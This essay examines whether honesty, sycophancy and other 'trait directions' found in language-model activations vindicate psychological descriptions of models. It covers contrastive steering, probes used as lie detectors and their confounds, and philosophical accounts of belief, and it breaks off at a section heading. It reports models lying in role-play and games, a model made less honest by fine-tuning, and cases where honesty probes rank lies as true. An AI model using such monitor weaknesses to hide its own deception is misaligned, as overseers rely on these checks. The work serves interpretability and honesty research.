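# Do Trait Directions Inside Language Models Vindicate Psychological Descriptions of Them?

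## How trait directions are found and used

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one piece at a time, computing long lists of numbers for each piece that nobody designed by hand. Researchers have found directions in those numbers associated with psychological words such as honesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), power-seeking, and compassion. They can measure how far a model's internal state lies along one of these directions, or push the state along it and watch the behavior change. Developers want to use these directions to monitor and control models. The directions also bear on the more basic question of whether psychological descriptions of these systems describe anything inside them or are only a convenient way of talking about their output.

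In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues worked with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta. They wrote 50 short scenarios in which the opening instructions gave the model a job and told it about a specific failure of its own, such as missing a security hole in a code review. The affected user then asked about the failure. Each scenario had two versions, identical except for a closing instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect. They computed one direction from the model's replies and labeled it honesty. Then they pushed the model's internal state along this direction while it answered MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty separately from accuracy. The honesty score rose from 53.6 percent to 81.2 percent with one method of pushing and to 75.5 percent with another.

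This result may show that the model has something inside it that deserves the name honesty, and that the intervention strengthened it. Or it may show only that the difference between two kinds of instruction can be used to steer the model's behavior. To decide between these interpretations, we need to know where the direction came from.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama-3.3-70B. The two main components of a layer are attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at each token separately. Each component computes an update and adds it to the list, so the list after any layer equals the starting list plus all the updates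 so far. This running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes it as a shared channel through which the components exchange information.

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. In a large model, the list has several thousand entries. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, these entries specify a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space, and a trait direction is one that researchers have labeled with a trait word.

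Later layers work from the running total, so if an experimenter adds a vector partway through the model, it reaches all the layers after that point, much as if the model's own components had added it.

### From paired texts to a direction

The usual way to get a trait direction is contrastive extraction. The experimenter prepares two sets of texts that differ, ideally, only in the trait, runs the model on both, and records the activations at a chosen layer. Averaging within each set and subtracting gives the direction:

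v = mean(h+) − mean(h−)

Here h+ stands for the activations on the honest texts, h− for those on the dishonest ones, and v for the direction. The subtraction cancels what the two sets share, which is nearly everything. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) gives the example of two prompts that ask for the capital of France, one describing the model as honest and the other as dishonest. The activations at the end of the prompts are about 95 percent the same, yet the model answers "Paris" after the first and "Berlin" after the second. Contrastive extraction is meant to isolate the few percent that differ.

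Researchers find trait directions using different prompts, tokens and calculations. Activation addition uses a single pair of prompts, while contrastive activation addition averages over many (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behavior and takes the directions from the last token of the prompt, before the model replies. Herbster and colleagues instead averaged over the tokens of the reply. They also fitted a classifier rather than subtracting averages, though the resulting direction was close to the difference between the averages. Researchers also have to choose a layer, usually by trying many. For honesty in Llama-3.3-70B, steering worked best near layer 26.

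To read with a direction, one multiplies each entry of an activation by the matching entry of v and adds up the products. Dividing the total by the length of v gives the projection, and a large projection counts as a lot of the trait. To steer with it, one adds a multiple of v to the activation while the model runs:

h' = h + a·v

The experimenter chooses the number a. A positive value pushes toward the honest texts and a negative value toward the dishonest ones. The model's learned weights don't change. Too large a value garbles the output. Even at well-chosen strengths, adding the same amount to every token lowered the model's results on all three general ability tests that Herbster and colleagues ran. Their MASK figures come from two variants that leave a token alone if its projection already lies on the honest side of a cutoff.

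### A two-number example

Suppose activations had only two entries, the first rising with honesty and the second with reply length, and the experimenter didn't know this. Honest replies average (3, 1) and dishonest replies (1, 1). Then v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0), which points along honesty and not length. Reading with v scores the average honest reply at 3×2 + 1×0 = 6 and the average dishonest reply at 2, so a cutoff at 4 separates them. Steering the dishonest average with a = 1 moves it to (3, 1), the honest average.

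Suppose the honest replies are also longer, as they might be if admitting a mistake takes more words than denying it. Their average is now (3, 4), and v becomes (2, 3), which depends more on length than on honesty. On the texts used to compute it, v appears to work better than the clean direction, because the honest average scores 3×2 + 4×3 = 18 and the dishonest average scores 5, a much wider gap. But it can misclassify other replies. A long lie at (1, 4) scores 14, and a short honest reply at (3, 1) scores 9, so a cutoff halfway between 5 and 18 classifies the lie as honest and the honest reply as a lie.

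Adding (2, 3) to the dishonest average gives (3, 4), which raises both the honesty entry and the length entry. An experimenter who scored only honesty would therefore report that steering succeeded and miss the fault. Inspecting v wouldn't reveal it either, because the entries of real activations have no labels.

*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) points out that contrasting sets often differ in length, syntax, wording, answer format and framing, so the direction may encode those differences instead of the intended concept. It builds its own contrasts from lists of clue words and discards any pair of lists whose lengths differ by more than two tokens. *AmbiSteer* (2026) raises the same problem for directions that come from whole replies. *Rift* (2026) checked for the effect of length afterwards. Its prompts asking for lies were longer than its honest ones, so it padded the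 honest prompts with filler until the token counts matched. Its measure of how widely the activations spread still separated the two on all 20 test facts. This rules out token count as the explanation, but the lie prompts were also role-play instructions, and the padding did not control for that difference.

Answer labels can cause the same problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that judge whether one statement contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradictory items, these models succeeded almost exactly when they answered "contradiction" and failed when they answered "entailment". Comparing successes with failures therefore captured a preference between two labels instead of the intended better reasoning.

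### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off activations. *Telling FIBS* (2026) defines the standard form as a logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer and one token. The regression learns a weight for each entry of the activation vector from labeled examples, adds up the weighted entries, and converts the total into a probability. The weights also form a direction, so probing and contrastive extraction overlap. For example, projecting activations onto a difference of averages and applying a cutoff gives the "mass-mean probe" of *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026). High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but Barez and colleagues stress that it does not show that later layers use this information. A probe may also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the property in the examples.

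Contrastive extraction starts with a trait word and looks for a matching direction, whereas with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the directions are found first and named afterward. An SAE is a separate network trained to reconstruct activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list, commonly four to eight times as long for middle layers, in which nearly all entries are zero. Each entry corresponds to a direction, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the few directions whose entries are not zero. Training keeps down both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total size of the nonzero entries. Each direction in the resulting dictionary is called a feature, and people or automated systems name it after going through the texts that activate it most strongly. The features found depend partly on how the training went. SAEs are motivated partly by the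 superposition hypothesis. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) explains this as the idea that a network holds more concepts than its activations have entries by letting their directions overlap.

### Representation engineering

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named this family of methods and set many of its aims. Others had already trained probes and added difference vectors to activations. Zou and colleagues proposed working from the top down, starting with a high-level concept such as honesty or morality and looking for the pattern of activity that goes with it, whereas the dominant approach started from neurons and their circuits. They compared their procedure to brain imaging, since they presented a stimulus, recorded the activity and fitted a linear model to it.

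To find a direction for honesty, they took true statements from an existing dataset and placed each one after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. They then took the first principal component of the paired differences, the single direction along which the differences vary most, rather than their average. This direction distinguished held-out examples of the two instructions with over 90 percent accuracy. When they subtracted it, a model that had been answering correctly placed the world's highest mountain in the United States. Adding it made a model instructed to lie give the correct answer, Mount Everest in the Himalayas.

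The benchmark gains were smaller than one might expect from these demonstrations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, adding one fixed direction raised accuracy from 31.0 to 34.1 percent for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and from 35.9 to 42.4 percent for one with 13 billion. A method that takes more computation, because it recomputes the difference between an honest and a dishonest prompt for every input, reached 47.9 and 54.0 percent.

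Zou and colleagues distinguish honesty from truthfulness. They call a model truthful if it avoids false statements, and honest if it asserts what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. They also found that their lie detector responded to passages in which the model only wrote about lying, including one in a reply that truthfully reported a bad grade and mentioned the temptation to "say that I did better". In a parallel experiment on utility (how good or bad a situation is), logistic regression found the direction that read utility most accurately, but steering with it hardly changed the output. The direction found by taking the difference of averages worked well for both reading and steering.

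The field then grew quickly. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 130 papers and counted over 100 from the preceding year alone. They describe a common pipeline that finds a model's representation of a concept, such as a personality trait, and then uses it to control behavior. They state that the approach assumes models represent such concepts, which is the point in dispute for trait words. The arithmetic also depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts as directions. Bartoszcze and colleagues find much stronger support for its weak form, that some concepts are directions, than for its strong form, that all are. In their survey, Barez and colleagues treat steering as a way both to change behavior and to test whether a direction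 influences it, but they warn that successful steering does not by itself explain how the model produces the behavior.

### Two readings of a direction that works

On one reading, the trait word names a real structure in the model that helps produce honest answers across many situations, and the direction captures it. Zou and colleagues wrote in this spirit of "a consistent internal concept of truthfulness". The best support in the Herbster study is that its direction, extracted from scenarios about owning up to failures, also worked in very different settings. One was *Among Us*, a game in which impostors win by lying to the other players. Steering the impostors toward honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49 percent to 95 percent with one variant and 80 percent with the other. Steering also raised the MASK score of a copy of the model that further training on risky financial data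 had made less honest, from 46.2 percent to 79.4 and 74.6 percent. A direction that reflected only quirks of 50 prompts would be unlikely to work in all these settings. But impostors would also lose more often if steering made them more forthcoming in general or worse at the game, so the win rate alone does not show that "honesty" is the right word.

On the other reading, the contrasting prompts yield a steerable correlate, meaning a direction that correlates with the word in the texts used to find it and changes behavior when added, but is not what the word means. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the honesty direction of Zou and colleagues in Llama-3.3-70B and tested it as a lie detector. They measured AUROC, the chance that a true answer ranks above a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. The direction scored 0.921 in a test where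 the model gave every false answer while playing a character, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. No true answer came with a character prompt, so a detector of character prompts would have done just as well. When true and false answers came with the same character prompt, the score was 0.824.

They then tested the direction on pairs of answers in which the true one disobeyed the user's instructions and the false one followed them. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and the correct answer comes in round brackets while a wrong one comes in square brackets. The direction scored 0.069, so it ranked the false answer above the true one in more than nine pairs out of ten. All but one of the earlier probes in the study also scored below chance. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that dishonesty and noncompliance are linked inside models because developers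 train them to be honest. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a related failure. Probes trained to tell honest from deceptive instructions did not rank actual lies consistently, and they still separated the instructions even when the reply stated nothing that could be true or false.

Activations do seem to represent truth separately from obedience, at least for plain facts, although the older recipe mixed the two. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases in which the instructions demanded the wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on the brackets test and 0.976 when true and false answers shared a character prompt. They expect more confounds to turn up, and a result from Google's Gemma 4 supports this. One of the older probes passed all three of their confound tests almost perfectly in that model, but still scored 0.171 when true and false answers shared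 a character prompt.

The arrow (2, 3) probably represents such directions better than either pure reading does. It has an honesty component, and adding it makes replies more honest, just as adding (2, 0) does. The two arrows are hard to tell apart on ordinary replies, but they give different results for the long lie and the short honest answer. To build such a case for a real model, an experimenter first has to guess which feature that accompanies honesty to vary.

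## What it would take to vindicate a psychological description

Even with a mixed direction like the arrow (2, 3), researchers can read and steer honesty up to a point. From there it is a short step to saying that the model has a trait of honesty and that researchers have found it. Written out, the reasoning runs:

1. A direction in activation space separates the behavior that the trait word describes from other behavior.
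2. Moving activations along the direction changes how much of that behavior the model shows.
3. The best explanation of both facts is that the model contains an internal structure which the trait word picks out.
4. Therefore the trait description is literally true of the model.

We can call this the vindication argument. To vindicate a trait word is to show that it picks out internal structure that explains the behavior the word describes. "Literally" excludes the looser sense in which "the sun is going down" is true, since that phrase is useful but isn't meant as astronomy.

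The separation premise has to be tested on new texts, above all texts in which the trait and the features that usually accompany it don't occur together. The brackets test of von Klinski and colleagues was one such test, and the older honesty direction failed it. How the texts were labeled also matters. If the label "honest" only records which prompt preceded a text, a direction that predicts the label is detecting the prompt. The evidence on control comes from steering, including comparisons with other directions of the same length and checks for side effects.

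The premise about explanation is much harder to test, and most of the disagreement is about it. Features that researchers found without using a trait label, and named only afterward, are evidence about it, as is agreement between methods that share few assumptions. The number of directions also matters. If honest behavior depended on five unrelated directions, separation and control might hold for each of them, but "honesty" would still not refer to a single structure. Work on emotion vectors tests the same premise for other vocabularies, as do comparisons between a model's main axes of variation and human personality traits.

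Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Llama-3.3-70B became much more honest when Herbster and colleagues steered it, but whatever structure their direction captures was in the model both before and after. The structure's existence therefore can't by itself make "this model is honest" true. At most it could show that "honest" is the right kind of word for the model, so that it makes sense to ask how honest it is.

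Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a distinction that clarifies what the premise about explanation requires. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain networks by their internal mechanisms. An explanation has behavioral faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the intermediate states it predicts at each layer match the model's actual activations. "It admitted the mistake because it is honest" may predict replies well, but it predicts nothing about layer 26. To test it for explanatory faithfulness, someone has to specify which internal states honesty consists of and then check them against the model's activations.

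Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has a unique explanation of this kind. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Sparse autoencoders yield coarser or finer features depending on the experimenter's choices, and researchers have no principled way to choose among the results. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists already accept more than one way of dividing up a system. One explanation treats a neuron's firing as a simple event, another treats it as a mechanism made up of ion channels, and neither is the only correct one. If the same is true of language models, a trait word could name a legitimate structure at a coarse grain that breaks up at a finer one, and whether the word counts as vindicated would depend partly on the explanation's purpose.

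### Five claims that are easy to run together

Reports of a "direction for honesty" can mean any of the following:

1. Researchers can decode the trait, because a probe reads it off activations.
2. Researchers can steer the trait by adding the direction.
3. The model represents the concept, so that something inside it stands for honesty.
4. The structure normally produces the model's own honest behavior, with nobody steering.
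5. One structure answers to the one word, across the situations in which people use the word.

A car illustrates how much some of these claims differ. A speedometer needle is a good guide to speed, but turning it by hand doesn't move the car. Towing the car changes its speed but doesn't show how the car usually moves. Explaining that requires looking at the engine, which corresponds to the claim about normal production.

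Each successive claim would support vindication more strongly, but the claims aren't strictly ordered by implication. A direction can allow decoding without steering, as with the utility direction of Zou and colleagues. A model might also represent honesty in order to write convincing characters, without that representation affecting whether its own answers are honest. The Herbster study supports decoding and steering, and its transfer to *Among Us* gives some support to the claim that a single structure is involved. It doesn't establish that this structure normally produces the behavior, because the experimenters induced the behavior by steering. Better evidence would come from disabling the structure in an unsteered model that was already answering honestly, and finding that it stopped answering honestly but otherwise changed little.

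### Vehicle and content

It is less obvious what it means for a model to represent a concept than what it means to decode or steer one. Williams and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the inner item the vehicle of a representation and the thing it stands for the content. If "honesty" names the content of a direction, the model may or may not be honest. Confusing what a model represents with what it has is easier here than with a Golden Gate Bridge direction, because a model might well be honest but obviously doesn't contain a bridge.

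Content is also hard to pin down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north tends downward, so the bacteria swim toward deeper water and away from the surface, where the oxygen is toxic to them. The alignment of the magnets is the vehicle, but its content could be magnetic north, down, or low oxygen, since it correlates with all three. Dretske held that a system represents what it has the function of indicating, which here is plausibly the way to water with little oxygen. Steering the bacteria with a bar magnet would not show which of the three the alignment represents.

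Honesty, length and obedience go together in many sets of texts, so it can be unclear which of them a direction represents. Williams and colleagues raise the general question of what makes a representation stand for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers haven't agreed on whether the answer lies in how the representation relates to inputs, outputs, training examples or other representations. The dispute has practical consequences. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher Harding's argument that iterative null space projection, an established technique, can't distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from a confound.

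Knowing what an internal state represents does not settle what attitude the system takes toward that content. Believing that a house is on fire and intending to set it on fire are different attitudes, though both represent the house being on fire. Similarly, a representation of lying might be active while a model reads about a lie, writes a liar's dialogue, judges whether someone else lied, or lies itself. The lie detector of Zou and colleagues responded to a truthful reply that mentioned the temptation to lie, so it may have been detecting a representation of lying when the model was not lying.

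Some trait words are defined in terms of other psychological words. On the standard definitions that Williams and colleagues review, to lie is to assert something one doesn't believe, and to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief. Jokes, fiction, role play and plain error can all contain falsehoods that aren't lies. So if an honest model is one that asserts what it believes, vindicating "honest" also requires finding something in the model that counts as a belief and something it does that counts as asserting, while vindicating "long-winded" requires neither. One could relax the definitions and call any persistently misleading output deceptive, but Williams and colleagues note that the hope of detecting deception from a model's internals depends on the definition that involves belief and intention.

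### What the realist and the pattern-finder require

How much a trait direction supports a psychological description depends on what one thinks psychological words are for. Philosophers have developed their positions on this mostly for belief, so these need some adapting to cover traits.

Jerry Fodor held the most demanding view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he took beliefs to be sentences in an inner language of thought. A person believes something if a sentence with that content is in their head and plays the right role, ready for use in reasoning and in working out how to get what they want. One of his reasons was that anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi, as we would expect if thoughts have parts that can be rearranged.

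A single direction can vary in strength, but it has no parts that can be rearranged like the words of a sentence, and honesty isn't a belief with its own content. A realist of Fodor's sort would do better to look for stored beliefs and the machinery that connects them to the model's assertions, and to call the model honest if its assertions normally matched its beliefs. An honesty direction might then be a setting of that machinery. This realist needs the claims about representation and normal production to be true, and would count decoding and steering only as evidence for them.

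Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) proposes a different test, on which a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. His example is a grid of 900 black and white dots, ten rows of ninety, printed as ten black, ten white, ten black and so on, so that bars appear. Random noise then flips some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the noise is light, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer. With enough noise, the rule and exceptions take at least as many bits as the full list, and then it hardly makes sense to say that the pattern is still there, even though the same program printed the dots.

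A simplified version of this test works for traits. Treat "honest" as a short description of a long record of replies, and let p be the share of replies that fit it. Standard information theory gives the cost of specifying which replies fit and which don't, in bits per reply:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Recording whether each reply is honest or dishonest takes 1 bit per reply. If the MASK score in the Herbster study is the share of honest replies, the unsteered Llama has p = 0.536 and an entropy H(p) of about 0.996 bits, so calling it honest barely shortens the record. At the steered score of 0.812, each reply takes about 0.70 bits, and at 0.95 it would take about 0.29. A more qualified description, such as "honest unless the truth would embarrass the user", might shorten the unsteered model's record more, and if it did, that would be the real pattern.

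None of this requires the pattern to match a process inside the system. Dennett produced similar-looking bars with a different process. He scattered black dots around five centers, then repeatedly placed a narrow window at random on the grid and gave all the dots in it the majority color. This produced bars with fairly sharp edges, though no step printed ten black dots and then ten white. Honest behavior could likewise arise from many small tendencies that aren't specifically about honesty. Dennett compares such regularities to the aerodynamic principles that a bird's wing conforms to without representing them.

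Dennett thought psychological descriptions could have causal force even if no inner structure matches them. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws more people in New York than in Tokyo because of what people in New York take it to mean, and changing its meaning would matter more than changing its typeface. So Dennett could accept from a model's behavior that it is honest, and that its honesty helps explain what it does, without assuming a matching structure inside. He also thought that two descriptions might do about equally well overall but differ on which cases are pattern and which are noise, with no deeper fact to decide between them. "Honest" and "obedient" could be two such descriptions of a well-behaved model, at least until someone devises cases in which only one of them predicts the reply.

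The Stanford Encyclopedia counts Dennett as a soft instrumentalist, someone who thinks beliefs are about as real as the equator. Hard instrumentalists say that there are no beliefs, although talking about them is useful. A hard instrumentalist about traits could accept every benchmark gain from steering and still reject the conclusion of the vindication argument. Eliminativists go further and want serious explanations to stop using psychological words, as chemistry stopped using "phlogiston". They would expect a model's internal structure not to correspond to trait words.

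### Why a dispositionalist can do without a direction

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel models his account of belief on personality traits. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), he holds that having an attitude is mainly a matter of being disposed to act and react in the ways people regard as characteristic of it. On his view, an extravert is someone who, other things being equal, enjoys parties, talks a lot, takes the lead in company and so on, and no deeper fact makes that person an extravert. His earlier paper *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* similarly describes being hot-tempered as little more than flaring up at small provocations and being slow to cool down.

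Schwitzgebel tests the view on two imaginary cases. In the first, a brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" in Andi's belief box. But if asked their height at birth, she would guess three feet. She would also assume that a giraffe as tall as a man wasn't a newborn, and would be surprised if a zookeeper told her the true figure. In the second, aliens called BetaHydrians trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, praise each other for such trades and look forward to going home with a load of molybdenum. Nobody knows what is inside them. He thinks most people would say that Andi doesn't have the belief and that the aliens do value molybdenum over gold.

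Suppose a language model in Andi's place has a clean, strongly active honesty direction but lies whenever lying is advantageous. That model isn't honest. A model that kept telling the truth under every temptation anyone could devise would be honest, even if every search for an honesty direction failed. So for a dispositionalist, finding a direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for the description to be correct. Schwitzgebel draws the same conclusion about people in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. He says it would be interesting to learn which neural architecture implements extraversion, but extraversion doesn't consist in that architecture.

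He concedes that some functionalists' view complicates this. They take a mental word to name whatever state fills a certain causal role in a given system, so if a direction filled the role of honesty in Llama, "honesty" would name that direction in Llama. But we would still have to know what honest dispositions are before we could tell which direction filled the role, so the behavior comes first on this view too.

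In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* Schwitzgebel objects that representationalists overcommit themselves about how minds work inside. The objection is weaker for language models, because researchers can inspect and alter every activation to test whether a claim about architecture is right.

Directions can also be useful evidence for a dispositionalist. A disposition covers untested situations, and knowing the mechanism helps predict what the model will do in them. If a model's honest answers depended on a structure that also tracked obedience, a dispositionalist would expect the model to be less honest when instructed to say something false, and could test this. Steering results are harder to use because adding a vector changes the model's dispositions. Any honest answers that follow are evidence about the steered model and only indirectly about the original.

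Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, turned this kind of view into a measurement that ignores the inside of the model altogether. Their trait measure is a function m that takes a record of contexts c and responses r and returns a score:

m(⟨(c₀, r₀), …, (cₙ, rₙ)⟩) = s

For truthfulness, s could be the percentage of questions that the model answers truthfully. They measure how consistently a model exhibits the trait by the mean squared deviation of its scores from s across samples, with a smaller deviation meaning greater consistency. They treat intention similarly. Suppose a model tells someone having a heart attack to call an ambulance, but suggests aspirin instead once it learns that an ambulance is on the way. Because the model changes its response when the outcome is already assured, it counts as having intended the call. Scores like s depend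 on which questions are sampled, however, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that question-answering captures only a narrow range of behavior, while Schwitzgebel's profile of dispositions covers far more.

A psychological description covers conscious experience as well as behavior. An extravert, for example, enjoys parties as well as attending them. Schwitzgebel therefore proposes the term "belief*" for systems that behave outwardly like believers but may lack experiences. A language model has a belief* if, among other things, it states the proposition consistently, relies on it in drawing conclusions, and doesn't abandon it without new evidence. In March 2025 he thought that models met this standard for well-known facts, such as the capital of France, but fell short on much else. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese, it answered iron and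 then, in the same reply, worked out that it was cobalt. Models have improved since then. One could define honesty* in the same way, but finding a trait direction wouldn't show that a model with honesty* is honest in the full sense, because the model may still lack the relevant experiences.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) separates "narrow" dispositionalists, who leave conscious experience out of their account of belief and desire, from "wide" ones, who include it. It applies these and more demanding theories to language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, and concludes that almost all the theories suggest such agents can have beliefs and desires. That conclusion is about what is possible for a class of systems, so it leaves open whether any particular model is honest.

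### Four standards for belief, applied to traits

For anyone who does want an internal structure, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling something inside a language model belief-like. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. They grant that many theories of belief don't require inner representations, but they looked inside because they thought the usual ways of working out beliefs from behavior would fail. They argued that one can't pay a model for winning a bet, and that the models of the time didn't plan ahead or do much besides produce text. The last point is out of date, because models now carry out long tasks as agents.

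Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. This standard is necessary, but it is easy to meet by accident. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

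Coherence means the readings fit together as beliefs should. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading, and if "Paris is in France" gets a high reading, its negation should get a low one. The method should also work for compound sentences.

Uniformity means that the same way of reading the representation works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein took as weak evidence against uniformity.

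The remaining standard, use, requires the model to draw on the representation as one draws on a belief when it works out what to output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. An experimenter then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, which offers some temporary protection, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief about umbrellas.

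Zare has applied these standards to emotion vectors, but some of them fit traits better than others. For truth, accuracy can be checked against agreed facts, such as where Paris is. We have no comparable set of facts about when a model is being sycophantic, so the accuracy of trait readings has to be checked against some independent judgment of the model's behavior. This makes the problem of coincidence worse, since the judges may themselves be responding to tone or length.

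Only part of the coherence requirement applies to traits. Traits don't combine logically the way sentences do, and no rule of probability links a trait such as sycophancy to anything else. But the reading along a trait direction should stay the same when someone rewords an exchange without changing what happened in it, and replies that score higher on a deceptiveness direction shouldn't also score higher on an honesty direction.

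Uniformity carries over to traits almost unchanged, and it is close to the claim that a single structure corresponds to each trait word. Honesty about a failed code review and honesty in a game should show up in the same way inside the model. Failing this requirement would be weaker evidence against a trait than it may seem, because people's traits are often patchy. Schwitzgebel describes a philosophy professor who sincerely says that people of all races are equally beautiful but whose spontaneous reactions favor white people. Asked whether she finds them equally beautiful, he answers "kind of". A patchy structure could therefore be the correct finding in a patchily honest model. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, meant to make the representation useful to the people studying it.

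Use is harder to establish for traits than for beliefs. True beliefs help with nearly any goal, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model bent on deceiving would benefit from them as much as a truthful one. Giving a model false beliefs about umbrellas should therefore make it worse at many tasks, which an experimenter can check independently. Honesty doesn't improve performance in this general way. After steering a model toward honesty, the obvious test is whether its answers are more honest, but a direction that merely correlates with honesty can pass that test too.

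They also discuss Harding's requirement that a representation be capable of misrepresenting, which they consider redundant for belief because anything that marks sentences as true can mark a false one as true. The requirement matters for traits. A direction that represents a reply as honest could do so while the model is lying, but a direction that instead helps make the model answer honestly has nothing to be wrong about. An experimenter who found high activation along the direction during a clear lie would have to decide whether it misrepresented the lie as honest or never had anything to do with honesty.

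A trait must also persist to some extent by definition, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must persist from one moment to the next. We don't call a person hot-tempered because of one bad afternoon. Ward and colleagues found that truthfulness held steady over an interaction in some contexts, but in others it mirrored how the model had been answering up to that point. A direction that followed those changes might track the state of the conversation accurately without being a direction for a trait.

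## Why naming a direction after its prompt can be circular

Researchers usually name a trait direction after the instruction that produced it. They tell a model to be honest and call the direction they compute from its replies the honesty direction. They often test it by steering the model along that direction and asking another model how honest the new replies are. When researchers use the same word to select the texts and to grade the result, a good grade may show little more than that the two models use the word similarly.

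### Where the trait word enters

*Persona Matters* (2026), a study of how steering affects short answers and their grading, used a common recipe to find directions for seven traits. For each trait, the model answered 20 questions under instructions that encouraged the trait and again under instructions that encouraged its opposite. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored every answer, and only those that got at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence were kept. The direction was the difference between the model's average activations under the two kinds of instructions.

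In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the experimenters also used the same judge to help choose the layer. They steered at many layers and, for each trait, picked the one where the judge's trait score was highest while the text stayed coherent. The trait word often appears again in the final scoring. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), for example, the judge's instructions name which of the Big Five traits to look for and list signs of it. The Big Five are the broad dimensions most widely used in personality research.

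The trait word can enter through the instruction, the filter, the choice of layer and the final score, and it can hide something different at each point. A model told to be honest writes the way it has learned that honest characters write, which may include a certain manner as well as truthfulness. The contrasting instructions may also differ in more than the trait. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about the quarter. The resulting direction could represent formality, email, or writing to someone other than a friend.

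The filter discards replies on which the instruction and the judge disagree, which are the ones that might reveal a mistake. It can also create a confound. Suppose again that activations have two entries, honesty and length. Half the replies to the honest instruction are (3, 1) and half are (3, 5), while half the replies to the dishonest instruction are (1, 1) and half are (1, 5). Length is balanced, so the difference between the averages is (2, 0), which reflects only honesty. But suppose the judge partly mistakes length for honesty and scores each reply by adding its two entries. If the experimenter keeps honest replies that score above 5 and dishonest replies that score below 5, only (3, 5) and (1, 1) remain, and the direction becomes (2, 4).

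The same judge then scores the steered replies. Adding (2, 0) raises its score by 2, and adding (2, 4) raises it by 6. Scaled down to the size of (2, 0), the second vector still raises the score by about 2.7, although it raises honesty by only 0.9 instead of 2. The judge's error of rewarding length therefore distorts the direction and then makes it score higher than one that changes only honesty. Choosing the layer by the same score would make this worse, because it would favor layers where steering easily lengthens replies.

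Steering can fail even when the test uses the same judge and tasks as the tuning. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports such a test, which it describes as the best case, and some directions still barely produced their trait or made the text incoherent. Bullet points, a formal tone and capitals for emphasis were among the easiest styles to steer in both models, and rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. The easiest styles tended to be ones that language models often use anyway. A test like this can therefore show that a trait is hard to steer, but it can't distinguish honesty from a manner that the judge mistakes for honesty, because both would get the same score.

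### Harmless and vicious circles

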